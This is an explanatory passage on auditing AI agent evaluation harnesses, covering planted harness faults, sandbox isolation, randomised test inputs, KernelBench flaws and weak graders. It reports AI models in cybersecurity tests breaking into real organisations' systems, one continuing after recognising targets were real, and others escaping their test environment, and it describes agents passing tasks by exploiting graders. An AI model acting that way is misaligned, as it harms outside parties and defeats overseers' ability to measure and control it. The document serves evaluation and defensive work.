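The short Python harness below is an invented example with four deliberate faults. The function `attempt` returns the program the agent wrote, and `grade` returns 1 if the program passes the tests and 0 if it fails.

```python
# Constructed example with four planted faults
import json
from sandbox import Sandbox
from agent import run_agent, APIError

def attempt(task, box):
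    box.copy_in(task["files"])
    try:
        return run_agent(task["prompt"], box, limit=120)
    except APIError:
        return ""

def grade(task, program, box):
    try:
        return box.run_tests(task["tests"], program)
    except Exception:
        return 1

def main(path):
    tasks = [json.loads(line) for line in open(path)]
    box = Sandbox()
    results = []
    for task in tasks:
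        try:
            program = attempt(task, box)
        except TimeoutError:
            continue
        results.append(grade(task, program, box))
    print(f"Score: {sum(results) / len(results):.1%}")
```

**API errors.** A search for `except` leads to the handler in `attempt`, which turns an API error into an empty program. To confirm the fault, the auditor disconnects the model and runs the harness. The harness finishes normally and prints 0.0%, the same score it would print for an agent that can't program.

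**Grader errors.** The same search finds the handler in `grade`, which returns a pass whenever the tests themselves crash. If the auditor removes the test files and leaves the model disconnected, the harness prints 100.0%.

**Shared sandbox.** The code creates `box` once, before the loop, and `copy_in` adds files without deleting any, so a file listing at the start of the second task would still show the first task's files. A correct program that reads every data file in its folder would then read the first task's data as well as its own.

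The `continue` statement skips any attempt that timed out, so `results` has no entry for it. Printing `len(tasks)` next to `len(results)` shows the difference.

Suppose this harness runs an agent on 200 tasks, and a correct harness would record 90 passes, or 45.0%. The correct harness would rerun attempts after an API error, repair any test that crashed, start each task in a new sandbox and count timeouts as failures. The faults affect 50 tasks, and no task is affected by more than one fault.

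| Fault | Tasks affected | Correct result | Recorded result | Score with only this fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| API error becomes an empty program | 16 | 8 passes, 8 failures | 16 failures | 82/200 = 41.0% |
| Grader error becomes a pass | 10 | 10 failures | 10 passes | 100/200 = 50.0% |
| Tasks share a sandbox | 4 | 4 passes | 4 failures | 86/200 = 43.0% |
| Timeouts leave the denominator | 20 | 20 failures | No result | 90/180 = 50.0% |
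| All four together | 50 | 12 passes, 38 failures | 10 passes, 20 failures | 88/180 = 48.9% |

With all four faults, the score is 3.9 points too high, and fixing only some of them can increase the error. People who run agents tend to complain about runs that the harness wrongly failed, so the team might fix the API errors and the shared sandbox first. The score would then rise to 100/180, or 55.6%, which is 10.6 points too high.

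A better harness would run each task in a new sandbox and record its status. The first run would then produce 82 passes, 72 failures, 20 timeouts, 16 API errors and 10 grader errors. Readers could see that the 26 tasks with API or grader errors still lack a valid verdict, so the score must lie between 82/200 (41%) and 108/200 (54%). Rerunning tasks and repairing tests would then determine the score within that range.

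### Isolating the agent

An agent that can run commands should not be able to read the answers, write to the grader's files or reach systems outside the test.

SWE-Lancer met one of these conditions but failed another, and an agent could score 100% on it without completing a job. Its containers, which are isolated environments on a shared machine, start each task in a clean state, but the agent could write to the disk that held its tests. A password stopped the agent from reading the tests but not from changing them. An auditor who asked only whether the benchmark used containers would have missed this, because the containers isolated the tasks from each other but not the agent from its grader.

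A harness can also leak correct answers through memory. In KernelBench, agents write fast programs for graphics processors. The harness runs the reference program first, in the same process as the agent's program, so the correct results may still be in memory when the agent's program starts. Running the two programs in separate processes and clearing the memory between them would remove this risk. More generally, a harness can copy the agent's finished work into a new sandbox and grade it there, unless the task depends on something still running in the old one.

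Agents can also use network access to bypass a task. In one CVE-Bench task, the agent must make a vulnerable web application contact a forbidden server. The grader checked only whether the server had received a request, and the agent could contact that server directly. Zhu and colleagues became suspicious because agents passed this task consistently in trial runs. When they blocked the direct route, success rates fell by 10%.

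*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a more serious failure, in which Anthropic's models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. The models were attempting capture-the-flag exercises, in which an agent breaks into a simulated network to find a hidden piece of information. Anthropic told the models in the prompt that they had no internet access, but the machines were connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that ran the test environment.

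In one exercise, the fictional target had the same name as a real company's website. When the model couldn't reach the simulated target, it attacked the real company and obtained credentials and access to a database with several hundred rows of production data. In another, the model published a malicious software package to a public registry. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. In the third, a model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application.

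Anthropic considers these incidents closer to a failure of the harness and its operation than a failure of model alignment. The company has an interest in that conclusion, and its own account gives some reason for concern about the models. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised in all four of its runs that the target was real and carried on, while a newer research model stopped once it reached the same conclusion. The harness was still at fault, because the prompt made a claim about the network that nobody had tested.

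According to Anthropic, carefully validating every internet path before the evaluations and monitoring the logs live would have helped reveal the problem sooner. Validating the paths is the better check for an auditor. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs to find six that involved an incident, about one in 23,500, so a random sample of 1,000 transcripts would have had only about a 4% chance of containing even one. A script that tries to contact an outside address from inside the sandbox, and stops the evaluation if it succeeds, should find an open connection before any agent uses it.

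Such a script would not detect every escape. Chan (2026), in *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*, also reported OpenAI's disclosure that its own models had hacked another company. Those models had exploited a previously unknown vulnerability to leave their test environment, so a connection test might have found nothing wrong. Evaluations of agents this skilled also need live monitoring and a way to stop a run.

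### When the environment changes

Isolation would also have protected OSWorld from the website changes that broke 13 of its 46 browser tasks. Its virtual machines give every task a clean start, but some graders depend on live websites, which the virtual machines can't control.

The 28-point loss that Zhu and colleagues reported for one agent, UI-TARS, is probably an upper limit. Thirteen of the 46 tasks (28%) were broken, so the agent could have lost 28 points only if it would otherwise have passed all 13. A weaker agent would lose less, so website changes can also narrow the measured gap between two agents.

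To find this kind of dependency, an auditor can search for web addresses, selectors that locate an item by its position on a page, and commands that download or install anything during a run. Buchanan and colleagues found that 12 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0 had drifted after release because packages, public APIs or web content changed. They removed the outside dependency where they could and otherwise pinned its version. Pinning a version makes results reproducible, but the test gradually becomes less like the software people use.

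Drift doesn't always distort the score. In one drifted task, only the reference solution needed repair, and the average pass rate was 58.3% both before and after the repair. Agents were evidently finding solutions that still worked. A failed reference solution is a reason to investigate a task, but the auditor must still check whether it affected agents' results.

### Looking for code that is missing

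An auditor can look for missing safeguards in an AI harness, as in a testbench, by starting from a list of what should be there:

- a log of every attempt, with the full trajectory and the time of each tool call
- a status for every task that separates agent failures from harness failures
- a sanity run, which tries a few tasks with known results after each change to the code
- a record of every check that the grader performed

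The last item matters because a grader can pass an agent without checking anything. In one Terminal-Bench task, a faulty environment build left the grader without the comparison data it needed, and it credited wrong outputs. After the repair, the average pass rate fell from 53.3% to 36.7%.

Litterick and colleagues recommend replacing ordinary `if` statements in testbenches with named assertions, which the simulator counts automatically each time they run. A Python harness usually has no such counter, so the grader has to output the number of comparisons it made. The harness can then reject any pass where that number is zero.

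They also read the log at its lowest level of detail to check whether it shows what happened without clutter and whether each message has the right severity. In their example, the log records a reset that interrupts a read as a warning and routine reads as information. If an AI harness records API failures only in its most detailed debugging log, few people will see them.

Someone also has to read the logs. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* warns that without reading traces it is impossible to tell an agent's mistakes from errors in the evaluation. The earliest incidents that Anthropic disclosed dated from April 2026. The evidence had been in the transcripts for months when the company started its review in late July and found the incidents within two days. An auditor should therefore ask who reads the logs, how often, and what they have found.

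### What the development process can show

Code reviews, style rules, automated tests and version control leave records that are quick to check and provide some evidence, but, like a testbench, they don't guarantee good code. Version control can show which code produced a published score, and a record of code reviews shows that a second person had the chance to object.

Chu and colleagues measured several of these qualities in the 31 safety benchmarks they studied, dating from November 2022 to November 2024. Two researchers independently tried to run each available repository, with a four-hour limit, and the better result was used. They got the example scripts to run for 68% of the benchmarks, but only 39% had scripts that ran without changes. The usual problems were mismatched package versions and file paths that existed only on the developer's computer.

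The study also scored the code with Pylint, a tool that checks Python programs for errors and poor style. Benchmarks whose code ran without changes had significantly more citations per day than those with no accessible code, but Pylint scores had no significant relationship with citations. A popular benchmark therefore isn't necessarily well written. Chu and colleagues didn't test whether the benchmarks' scores were correct, so their results can't show that well-written benchmarks grade more accurately. In the constructed harness, Pylint would flag `except Exception` because it catches too much, but would not detect the other three faults.

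Terminal-Bench 2.0 is a better test of what careful review can achieve. Before release, its tasks went through human review, checks with language models and attempts to exploit the graders. Within months, users had filed more than 50 reports of faulty tasks, and Buchanan and colleagues later repaired 28 of the 89 tasks. Their published categories show that eight of the repaired tasks had only drifted since release, so no earlier review could have caught them. The other 20 had a mismatch between instruction and grader or a problem with the environment, which reviewers could in principle have found. The number of faults the reviewers found and fixed is unknown, so these figures don't show that the reviews were useless.

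Automated tests cover only the situations that someone thought to include. In the constructed harness, three of the four faults are in code that runs only after something else has failed, so a test in which the API always responds would never reach them. The most informative check of a harness's own test suite is therefore to look for tests that deliberately cause failures, such as an API that stops responding, a grader that crashes, and an agent that runs out of time.

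## Test inputs that look random but are not

Random test generators can reach cases that people writing tests by hand don't think of. Chip engineers rely on randomised testing so heavily that, at the hardware company where Luu worked, they just called it "testing". On the hardware projects Luu knows of, hand-written tests took 1% to 25% of the test effort and found a much smaller percentage of the bugs. Luu also describes a database team that had failed to track down a storage fault in more than a month. Using a tool that generates random inputs, the team found five bugs in less than a day, each of which appeared in a database with a single record after at most five function calls.

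Random inputs also make it harder to fit a system to the test, because answers memorised from earlier cases are little help on newly drawn ones. Developers who know every test case can adjust a system to pass those cases without improving it at the wider job, and an AI model may have seen published cases during training.

People use "random" for at least four properties. Inputs are varied if they differ in ways that matter to the system under test, and unpredictable if nobody can work them out in advance. They are uniformly distributed if every possible value is equally likely, and representative if each situation comes up as often as it does in real use. An answer key that repeats A, B, C, D is uniform but completely predictable. A sample of last month's customer requests is representative, but it may contain no unusual requests.

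*Verification, coverage and maximization*, a blog post by Foretellix, which makes verification tools for autonomous vehicles, shows why uniformly random inputs can be a poor choice. Its example is a circuit that adds, subtracts, multiplies or divides two 32-bit numbers, with a budget of one million test runs. If the inputs are drawn uniformly, the chance that any run includes a zero is only about 1 in 2,000. Suppose the circuit multiplies numbers below 64 with a lookup table and uses a slower method for larger ones. Uniform draws would produce two numbers below 64 about once in 2⁵² runs, so the lookup table would almost certainly never be tested.

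The post recommends a "bug-finding" distribution. The tester gives extra runs to suspicious regions (such as zero, the largest value, and 63 to 65) and uses the remaining runs for all other values. Each run draws a new value from its region.

An AI harness can't simply oversample rare cases to find bugs, because its inputs determine a score. Suppose 1% of real flight bookings cross a year boundary, and an agent gets all of those wrong and everything else right. It scores 99% on representative inputs. If the tester raises the share of year-boundary bookings to 30%, the same agent scores 70%. Both figures are correct, but only the first estimates how the agent would do in use. A harness can both find bugs and estimate real performance if it reports each group of cases separately and weights the groups by their real frequency in the headline score.

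### Constrained-random stimulus

Chip engineers control randomness in their tests with constrained-random stimulus. They write rules that describe the allowed inputs, and a generator draws from those inputs at random. Marshall gives the example of testing a processor with random 32-bit words. Much of the effort would be wasted on words that aren't valid instructions, so the engineer constrains the words to be mostly valid.

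A small example from Litterick and colleagues has a mode, which is low or high, and a setting from 0 to 7. In words, the rules are:

- in low mode, the setting is between 0 and 3
- in high mode, the setting is 4 half of the time and otherwise 5, 6 or 7

In high mode, the generator picks a setting of 4 in half of the draws and each of 5, 6 and 7 in a sixth of them. It never produces an illegal pair, such as low mode with a setting of 6. An engineer who wants a test with only high-mode inputs can add one rule for that test without changing the generator.

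The same method would work for the invented sales task, in which an agent writes a program that totals sales by month. The rules could allow up to 500 records per file, require real dates, and give each file a 25% chance of having at least one month without sales. A reference program would compute the right totals for each new file. A program that crashes on an empty month would have a 0.3% chance (0.75²⁰) of processing 20 files without crashing.

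The rules for generating random inputs can contradict each other or exclude cases by accident. To check for this, Litterick and colleagues temporarily change a working test so that it randomises the same sequence a thousand times, and look for errors. An auditor can do the equivalent for an AI harness by generating a thousand tasks and running the reference solution on each one. This takes little compute because it doesn't require running a model.

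The method needs a reference program that can produce correct answers for new inputs, and many AI tasks have no such program. For those, the choice of which existing tasks to run may be the only random step.

### Warning signs in a testbench

Litterick and colleagues list several patterns that suggest a team's random stimulus is weaker than it looks.

Direct calls to simple random functions are the easiest to find, because an auditor can search for `$random` and `$urandom`. Each call draws one value independently, so the engineer has to program every relation between values by hand. These calls are also less stable than the UVM's own randomisation. In a stable scheme, a seed keeps producing the same values after someone edits an unrelated part of the testbench. If everything draws from a single stream, one extra draw changes every value after it.

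Another sign is a fixed series of calls with random arguments. A test might always write to one address and then to another, with random data each time. Because the order never changes, the test can't find a bug that appears only when the second write comes first. Litterick and colleagues prefer sequences, which are reusable objects whose contents other tests can constrain.

They also warn about regression lists full of "magic" seeds. An engineer saves a seed because it once exposed an interesting case, but a later change to the input-generation rules or the code can make the seed produce different inputs. The test still passes, so the old case appears to be covered when it probably isn't, and often nobody remembers what the case was. It is better to write a check for the case itself and change the rules so that the case comes up more often. Even after the team deletes the old seeds, it is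 very hard to work out which cases went untested in the meantime.

AI harnesses can have the same problem when a configuration file contains a seed but nobody has saved the inputs generated from it. A later version of the generator may produce different inputs from the same seed.

### A checklist for AI evaluations

The checklist below applies these ideas to AI harnesses. Its code fragments are examples, and searching for them will miss other ways of making the same mistake.

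| Problem | Usual cause | Sign in the code | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reused seed or duplicated worker streams | Parallel workers all start from the same seed | `seed(0)` inside the function that each worker runs | Count the distinct inputs across all workers |
| First rows taken as a sample | The file is in order of date, subject or difficulty | `[:N]` or `head(N)` with no shuffle before it | Compare the sample's subjects and dates with the whole file's |
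| Only one dimension varied | The generator randomises values and fixes everything else | Constants for size, format, language or number of steps | List the distinct values of each dimension |
| Inputs that cannot change the output | The right answer is the same across the whole input range | A narrow range, or operations that cancel out | Sensitivity test |
| Uneven answer positions | Writers put the right option in favourite places | No shuffle of the options | Chi-square test |
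| Template fields that move together | One counter picks an entry from every list | `names[i % 4]` next to `fares[i % 4]` | Count the combinations of each pair of fields |
| Clustered cases from a language model | A prompt asks a model for "random" cases | A prompt with "random" or "diverse" and no list of values | Count repeated names, numbers and plots |

When parallel workers share a random seed, they generate the same test cases, which makes the result look more precise than it is. Suppose eight workers each generate 125 cases from the same seed. The harness reports 1,000 cases, but only 125 are distinct. If an agent passes half of them and always gets the same result on identical cases, the standard error is about 4.5 percentage points, while a calculation based on 1,000 cases gives 1.6. Giving each worker a different seed, derived from one recorded seed, fixes this.

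If a file of 1,000 questions is sorted by subject, with 100 questions for each of ten subjects, a sample of the first 100 rows covers only one subject. Shuffling the file before sampling fixes this, but for a small sample it is safer to draw a set number of questions from each subject.

Linked template fields are harder to notice because each case looks fine on its own. Suppose a template for customer-service tasks has four names and four fares, and the same counter picks both. Only four of the 16 possible pairs ever appear. If one customer always has the non-refundable fare and an agent handles that customer badly, the auditor can't tell whether the agent is responding to the name or the fare. Lists of different lengths can still leave pairs out. With four names and six fares, the pattern repeats after 12 cases, so half of the 24 pairs never appear. Drawing each field separately fixes this,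 with rules to exclude pairs that make no sense.

### KernelBench

KernelBench shows how much damage a single fixed dimension can do. Scaling Intelligence Lab's announcement, *KernelBench*, describes 250 neural-network tasks. In each, an agent must write a faster kernel (a program for a graphics processor) to replace code written with PyTorch, a standard library. The harness compares the two programs' outputs on random inputs.

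The inputs are tensors, which are arrays of numbers. Each tensor has a shape (such as its number of rows and columns) and a memory layout (the order in which the computer stores the numbers). Zhu and colleagues found that the harness changed the numbers from trial to trial but never the shape or the layout. A kernel could therefore pass even if it was wrong for every other shape.

One example is a kernel that normalises rows of numbers. It divides each row among parallel threads and adds up their results. KernelBench graded the kernel as correct, even though it reads memory that holds no valid data when a row has fewer numbers than there are threads.

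To measure the problem, Zhu and colleagues sampled three generated kernels for each task in KernelBench's first level. They asked OpenAI's o3-mini to look for flaws in the kernels and write a test for each one it found, then checked the tests by hand. They ran the tests on all the kernels from an earlier project by Lange and colleagues and found that KernelBench had overstated the share of correct kernels by about 31 percentage points.

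All of those kernels came from one project, so the figure may differ for other systems. Some of them also arguably weren't wrong. *Measuring Automated Kernel Engineering* (2025), by METR, a research organisation that tests AI capabilities, lists fixed shapes among KernelBench's limitations but adds that they represent some real uses. A company that only processes one size of tensor doesn't need a kernel that handles others. The task should specify which sizes a kernel has to support, and the harness should test that range.

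A later study, *A Contract-Grade Verifier for LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* (2026), also found that 1,487 kernels, or 56.4% of a set of already accepted kernels, passed KernelBench's check but failed a stricter one. Only 14 kernels passed the stricter check and failed KernelBench's. One kernel returned an invalid number when given an ordinary input of one million. When KernelBench's tolerance for numerical error was much tighter, 1,263 kernels still passed its check and failed the stricter one, so a loose tolerance explains only a small part of the gap. The stricter check also tests things some users may not care about, such as how a kernel reuses memory.

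### Why more draws don't help

*MultiKernelBench* (2025) extends this kind of benchmark to other processors and tests each kernel on five random inputs. It reports that five tests often give the same verdict as 100, and concludes that a small number is generally enough. The comparison shows only that five inputs are enough to represent the distribution they are drawn from. If an input drawn from that distribution triggers a fault with probability *q*, *n* independent draws miss the fault with probability (1 − *q*)ⁿ. When *q* is zero, neither 5 nor 100 draws will find it.

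In *Measuring the Checker*, Du, Luu and colleagues (2026) put small faults into correct kernels and kept 7,384 that at least one valid input could expose. KernelBench's five inputs missed 16.9% of them. The miss rate was higher, at 22.9%, for faults in code that handles the edges of the data, because the official input sizes divide evenly into blocks and the code for leftover pieces never runs.

Two inputs per problem, chosen for the faults they expose, caught 98.0% of the faults that Du and colleagues planted, compared with 83.1% for the five official random inputs. When the researchers tested two inputs on faults they had not used to select them, the inputs caught 94.8%. These figures cover only the kinds of fault that the researchers planted, and real kernels may have others.

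*KernelBench-Verified* (2026), an attempt to repair KernelBench, added hidden tests. According to Du and colleagues, these tests multiply each problem's usual inputs by 1, 3, 0.01 and −1. The scaling varies the inputs' values, which already varied, but their shape stays fixed. The new inputs raised the share of faults caught by 4.0 percentage points, and a tighter tolerance added another 4.5.

Harsher inputs can also make a test reject correct code. *The Correctness Illusion in LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* (Sarkar, 2026) tested 24 kernels with seeded random inputs, caught all nine with planted bugs and passed all 15 correct ones. Du and colleagues rebuilt the method and found that it rejected correct kernels 107 times. Their version may differ from Sarkar's because they had only the published description, not the code, but they also tested it on far more problems.

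The false rejections come from rounding. Two correct kernels may add the same numbers in different orders and get slightly different totals. With very large positive and negative numbers, that difference can exceed the tolerance. Du and colleagues made a similar mistake in an early version of their audit, when they guessed at a distribution and chose values that were too large. A generator should limit the size of its values as well as vary them, and the auditor should run a known correct solution on every input before using that input to judge other solutions.

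Some newer harnesses do vary the shape. *AutoKernel* (2026) tests each kernel with 8 to 10 input configurations and three data types, then with sizes such as 1,023 and 4,097, which are one away from a power of two. *CompoundingKernel* (2026) reruns kernels on sizes that the benchmark never includes. If the reference code fails on one of these sizes, the failure doesn't count against the kernel.

### Inputs that cannot change the output

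ReLU, a common operation in neural networks, returns positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero. If every test input is negative, the right answer is always zero, so a program that ignores its input and returns zero passes. Zhu and colleagues note that choosing the negative numbers at random does not help detect such a program.

Inputs that are all positive cause the opposite problem. Du and colleagues report that KernelBench's official inputs lie between 0 and 1, where ReLU changes nothing, so a kernel that leaves ReLU out still passes. But *KernelBench v0.1*, the benchmark's release notes from Scaling Intelligence Lab, describes the default as a normal distribution, which includes negative numbers. The distribution may depend on the version, so an auditor should check the code for the version in use.

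METR found such tasks when it adapted KernelBench for its own research. It filtered out 45 of the 250 tasks (43 according to the release notes) because their outputs were so close to zero that rounding errors would dominate, barely changed with the random seed, or were too uniform. One removed type was mean(softmax(x)). Softmax turns a list of numbers into positive shares that add up to 1, so the mean of *d* shares is always 1/*d*. Another was relu(x − 2), which is always zero if x lies between 0 and 1.

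Other tasks became insensitive to their inputs because of their size. A task that averages a huge number of random values gives nearly the same result every time, because the variations cancel out. METR fixed some of these tasks by also randomising the spread of the inputs, but warned that some of the remaining tasks were probably still flawed.

The benchmark's maintainers then patched most of the affected tasks and replaced only those they couldn't fix. They kept some operations that METR had flagged, on the grounds that real models use them. They also added a function, off by default, that draws from several distributions. *KernelBench-Verified*, published about 17 months after METR's post, still had to exclude three problems whose correct output is always zero.

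A sensitivity test finds these cases without running any AI system. The auditor draws pairs of different inputs, computes the correct output for each input, and counts the pairs whose outputs differ. The table shows the result for ReLU when the input is a single number.

| Operation | Inputs | Pairs with different correct outputs |
|---|---|---|
| mean(softmax(x)) | Any list of a fixed length | 0% |
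| relu(x − 2) | Uniform between 0 and 1 | 0% |
| relu(x − 2) | Standard normal | 4.5% |
| relu(x) | Uniform between 0 and 1 | 100% |

In the third row, x exceeds 2 in about 2.3% of draws, and at least one of two draws exceeds 2 4.5% of the time. For a large tensor, the auditor should count separately for each position, because at least one of a million numbers will almost always differ.

The test's main weakness appears in the last row, where every new input changes the output but a program without ReLU would still pass. The test shows that the output depends on the input, but not that it depends on the operation the task is meant to test. To check that, the auditor can remove the operation from the reference solution and see whether any output changes.

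If 100 random pairs all give the same output, the true rate of differing pairs is probably below 3%. *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (2025) uses a similar rule to filter KernelBench, dropping tasks whose output varies by less than 0.01 across random input seeds.

The test also works for agents. Suppose a benchmark asks whether customers qualify for a refund, and the right answer is "no" in 90% of cases. Two random cases then have different answers only 18% of the time (1 − 0.9² − 0.1²), and an agent that always refuses scores 90%. A low result doesn't always mean the task is bad, since most real requests might deserve a refusal. But the agent's score is hard to interpret unless the harness reports results for the "yes" and "no" cases separately.

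### Uneven answer positions

In a multiple-choice test with four options, the right answer should appear in each position about equally often. Suppose an auditor counts 1,000 questions and finds 310 right answers at A, 260 at B, 230 at C and 200 at D. A chi-square test shows whether chance could plausibly explain the imbalance. For each position, the auditor takes the difference between the actual and expected counts, squares it and divides by the expected count, which here is 250:

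χ² = (60² + 10² + 20² + 50²) / 250 = 6,600 / 250 = 26.4

With four positions there are three degrees of freedom, because the first three counts determine the fourth. The 5% threshold is 7.81, so fair shuffling would exceed it only one time in 20. A value of 26.4 would come up less than once in 100,000 fair shuffles, so the positions almost certainly weren't random.

The chi-square result doesn't show how much an agent can gain from the imbalance. Here, an agent that always answers A scores 31% instead of 25%. If the test had only 100 questions in the same proportions, that agent would still score 31%, but χ² would be 2.64, well below the threshold. An auditor should therefore report the best score from a constant answer alongside the chi-square result.

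The chi-square test also ignores order. The repeating key A, B, C, D gives a χ² of zero, although anyone could predict the next answer. Counting how often each pair of consecutive answers occurs would expose the pattern. Shuffling the options with a recorded seed fixes either fault, but options that depend on their position, such as "all of the above", should stay in place.

### "Random" cases written by a language model

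Developers increasingly ask language models to write test questions, and models are poor at choosing at random. *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players* (2026) asked models to write multiple-choice questions with the right answers spread evenly over the positions. The models failed to do this, and they also failed to follow specified demographic proportions when they generated descriptions of people.

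*Mutual Debiasing via Dual-Seed Comparison for Probabilistic Sampling in Large Language Models* (2026) tested a simpler request. Each model wrote 1,000 "random" strings of 16 characters, chosen from the 95 printable characters on a standard keyboard. If the choices were uniform, each character would appear about 168 times in the 16,000. The models favoured characters such as # and @ and almost never used some others. Every model failed a test of uniformity, which measures the largest gap between the actual and expected cumulative shares. That gap averaged between 8.2 and 19.7 percentage points, depending on the model.

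Language models are also biased when they pick numbers. *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (2026) reports that they favor certain positions in a list and the number 42, probably because 42 is common in training data. It also found that sufficiently powerful models can generate fairly good random numbers if they use a tool or work through a random-number algorithm. That takes a lot of compute, and the model has to keep track of the algorithm's state between calls.

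These studies measured characters, numbers, positions and demographic traits, but not the plots of test scenarios. Models probably don't choose plots any more evenly than they choose digits. To check a set of model-written cases, an auditor can count the distinct names in 200 of them and calculate what share the five most common names account for. Plots need a rougher method, such as labelling each case by its main problem and outcome and counting the labels.

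A better design leaves the random choices to ordinary code. A seeded generator picks the name, the amount, the type of problem and the position of the right answer from prewritten lists. The language model then writes the text around those choices, and a script checks that the text contains them.

A language model can be a good source of deliberately difficult test cases, even if it can't supply a fair random sample. Du and colleagues asked a model to expose 1,154 planted faults that KernelBench's inputs had missed. Random inputs caught 21.6% of them. Inputs from a model told only that the tests might miss subtle bugs caught 42.9%. Describing the main kinds of fault to the model raised this to 61.0%, though with more attempts.

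### Reproducible inputs and paired comparisons

If random inputs give every run different tasks, nobody can reproduce a score, and one model may beat another only because it got easier tasks. Fixed inputs avoid both problems.

A seed gives the benefits of a fixed list of inputs without tying the benchmark to that list forever. The harness draws the inputs once for each release, records the seed and gives every model the same inputs. *RESOLVE* (2026), a tool for checking kernels, draws inputs from ten families of distributions and seeds them so that it can replay any run exactly. The same seed can produce different inputs after the code changes, so the harness should also save the generator's version and the inputs themselves. The seed controls only the inputs, so an agent may still behave differently when it repeats a task.

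Using the same draw of tasks for every model also makes comparisons more precise. Suppose two models attempt the same 1,000 tasks. The first passes 600 and the second 570, a gap of 3 percentage points, with 60 tasks that only the first passes and 30 that only the second passes. Only the 90 tasks on which they differ add uncertainty, so the standard error of the gap is about 0.9 points. If each model had received its own random draw, the standard error would have been about 2.2 points, and the gap could easily have been due to chance.

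Drawing new test inputs for the next release keeps developers from fitting their systems to the old ones. As after a repair, the owner should run some of the same models on both releases to link the scores. The owner also has to keep the new seed private until the evaluation is over, because anyone with the seed and the generator can produce the whole test in advance.

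## Checking the graders

Varied inputs are useful only if the grader judges the results correctly. Most AI harnesses use one or more of the four kinds of grader in this table. The questions draw on the checklist by Zhu and colleagues.

| Grader | What it compares | Questions for the auditor |
|---|---|---|
| String matching | The agent's answer with a stored answer | Does it accept other wordings of the right answer? Does it reject an answer that negates the right one or lists every possibility? How easy is the answer to guess? |
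| Unit tests | The results of the agent's code with expected results | Who checked the tests? Which requirements have no test? Do repeated runs give the same verdict? |
| End-state comparison | The final database, files or settings with a stored state | Does it accept every state that a successful agent could reach? Does it detect damage elsewhere? Could a trivial change pass? |
| Model judge | The agent's answer with a stored answer or written criteria, using a language model | How often does it agree with people? Does it give the same verdict twice? Which wrong answers does it accept? |

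### String matching

A whole-string grader accepts an answer only if it exactly matches the stored answer, while a substring grader accepts any answer that contains it. Suppose the stored answer is "90 minutes". The whole-string grader rejects "an hour and a half" and "The journey takes 90 minutes", which are both right. The substring grader also rejects "an hour and a half", but it accepts "The journey does not take 90 minutes" and a reply that lists every duration from "1 minute" to "100 minutes".

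Short answers make false passes more likely. The required text in a τ-bench task can be as short as "4", which many long replies contain by accident. An agent can also pass 2% of the airline tasks and 3.6% of the retail tasks by outputting the whole database, because these tasks require text copied word for word from it.

WebArena has a similar weakness, because its substring grader ignores anything an agent adds to the right answer. WebArena also uses a language model to grade some answers, and that model makes mistakes. Zhu and colleagues estimate that these faults inflate agents' performance by 1.4% to 5.2%. Even an error that small could reverse the ranking of two agents with similar scores if only one of them writes long replies.

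Developers can avoid most of these errors by telling the agent to put a single answer in a named field and having the grader compare only that field. For times, dates and amounts, the grader should also convert both answers to the same units before comparing them.

### Unit tests

Unit tests pass a wrong program when the test data happen not to expose its error. In one SWE-bench task, the agent has to fix how seaborn, a Python plotting library, fits a curve to pairs of x and y values when some are missing. One agent's fix removed the missing x values and the missing y values separately. In the test, x and y are missing from the same five rows, so the remaining values are still paired correctly and the fix passes.

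If a row has a y value but no x value, the lists have different lengths and the program stops with an error. If one row lacks x and another lacks y, the lengths match, but the program probably pairs the wrong values. A test with a gap in only one column would have caught the fault.

Tests can also fail correct work for reasons unrelated to the code. SWE-Lancer's tests simulate a whole user session and have fixed time limits, so a correct program may fail on a slow machine. An auditor can check for this by running the reference solution several times under heavy load.

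### Comparing end states

A task may have several correct end states, and a grader that stores only one will reject the others. BIRD has this problem. It grades a database query by comparing the rows returned with those from a stored query. One task asks for details of the country with the smallest population. If two countries tie, one reasonable query returns both and another returns only one, but the grader accepts only the result that matches the stored query's result.

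The reference query may also be wrong. Zhu and colleagues cite corrections by the company Arcwise, which found errors in 11.65% of the reference queries in a sample of about 500 BIRD tasks.

False passes occur when the grader checks too little of the final state. τ-bench compares the whole database, so it detects an unwanted change anywhere. WebArena and OSWorld check only the parts that the task should change, so an agent could complete the task, delete something unrelated and still pass.

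A grader can also give credit for evidence that an action was attempted, even if the action had no effect. In one kind of attack in CVE-Bench, the agent makes a database pause and infers hidden data from the length of the delay. The grader searched the database's log for the pause command, but a command can appear in the log without running. This error overstated agents' performance by 32.5%. A grader could instead check the effect by storing a random value in the database and requiring the agent to report it.

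The same fault could occur in a harmless task. If an agent has to back up a folder, a grader that searches the trajectory for the backup command shows only that the agent typed it. Restoring the backup and comparing its files with the originals would show whether the backup worked.

### Checking the specification, not one implementation

To avoid false fails, chip engineers have a rule that a scoreboard should check only what the specification requires, not a design's internal timing or signals. Litterick and colleagues illustrate this with a router that sends data packets to a chip's ports. If the target port has no power, the packet must go to port 0.

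Packets take time to cross the router, and the target port can lose power while a packet is on its way. The specification doesn't define where that packet should go, so the better scoreboard records the target's power both when the packet enters the router and when it leaves. A simple scoreboard would look up the target's power only when it checks the packet, and use that to decide whether to expect the packet at the target or at port 0.

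| Target's power when the packet enters | Target's power when the packet leaves | Accepted destination |
|---|---|---|
| On | On | Target |
| Off | Off | Port 0 |
| On | Off | Either |
| Off | On | Either |

In every case, the scoreboard also requires the packet to arrive in one piece and at only one port. It accepts more than one outcome only where the specification leaves a choice.

Tests that reject valid solutions usually break this rule. Many of the faults that OpenAI's audits found in SWE-bench were of this kind, including the pylint tests that import a function that doesn't appear in the task description. In the invented sales task, the prompt doesn't specify an order for the months. A fair grader would accept any order but still require each month to appear exactly once with the right total.

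To apply the rule, an auditor takes each comparison in the tests and looks for a sentence in the prompt, or an established behaviour of the software, that requires the behaviour being tested. Comparisons of exact error messages, output order and internal data types are especially suspect. If nothing requires the behaviour, the benchmark's owner should remove the comparison or add the requirement to the prompt.

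Litterick and colleagues warn that replacing a badly designed scoreboard takes a huge effort, but engineers can build the new one while the old one still runs. A benchmark's owner can likewise run the old and new graders on saved attempts, then read the attempts on which they disagree.

### Traceable checks

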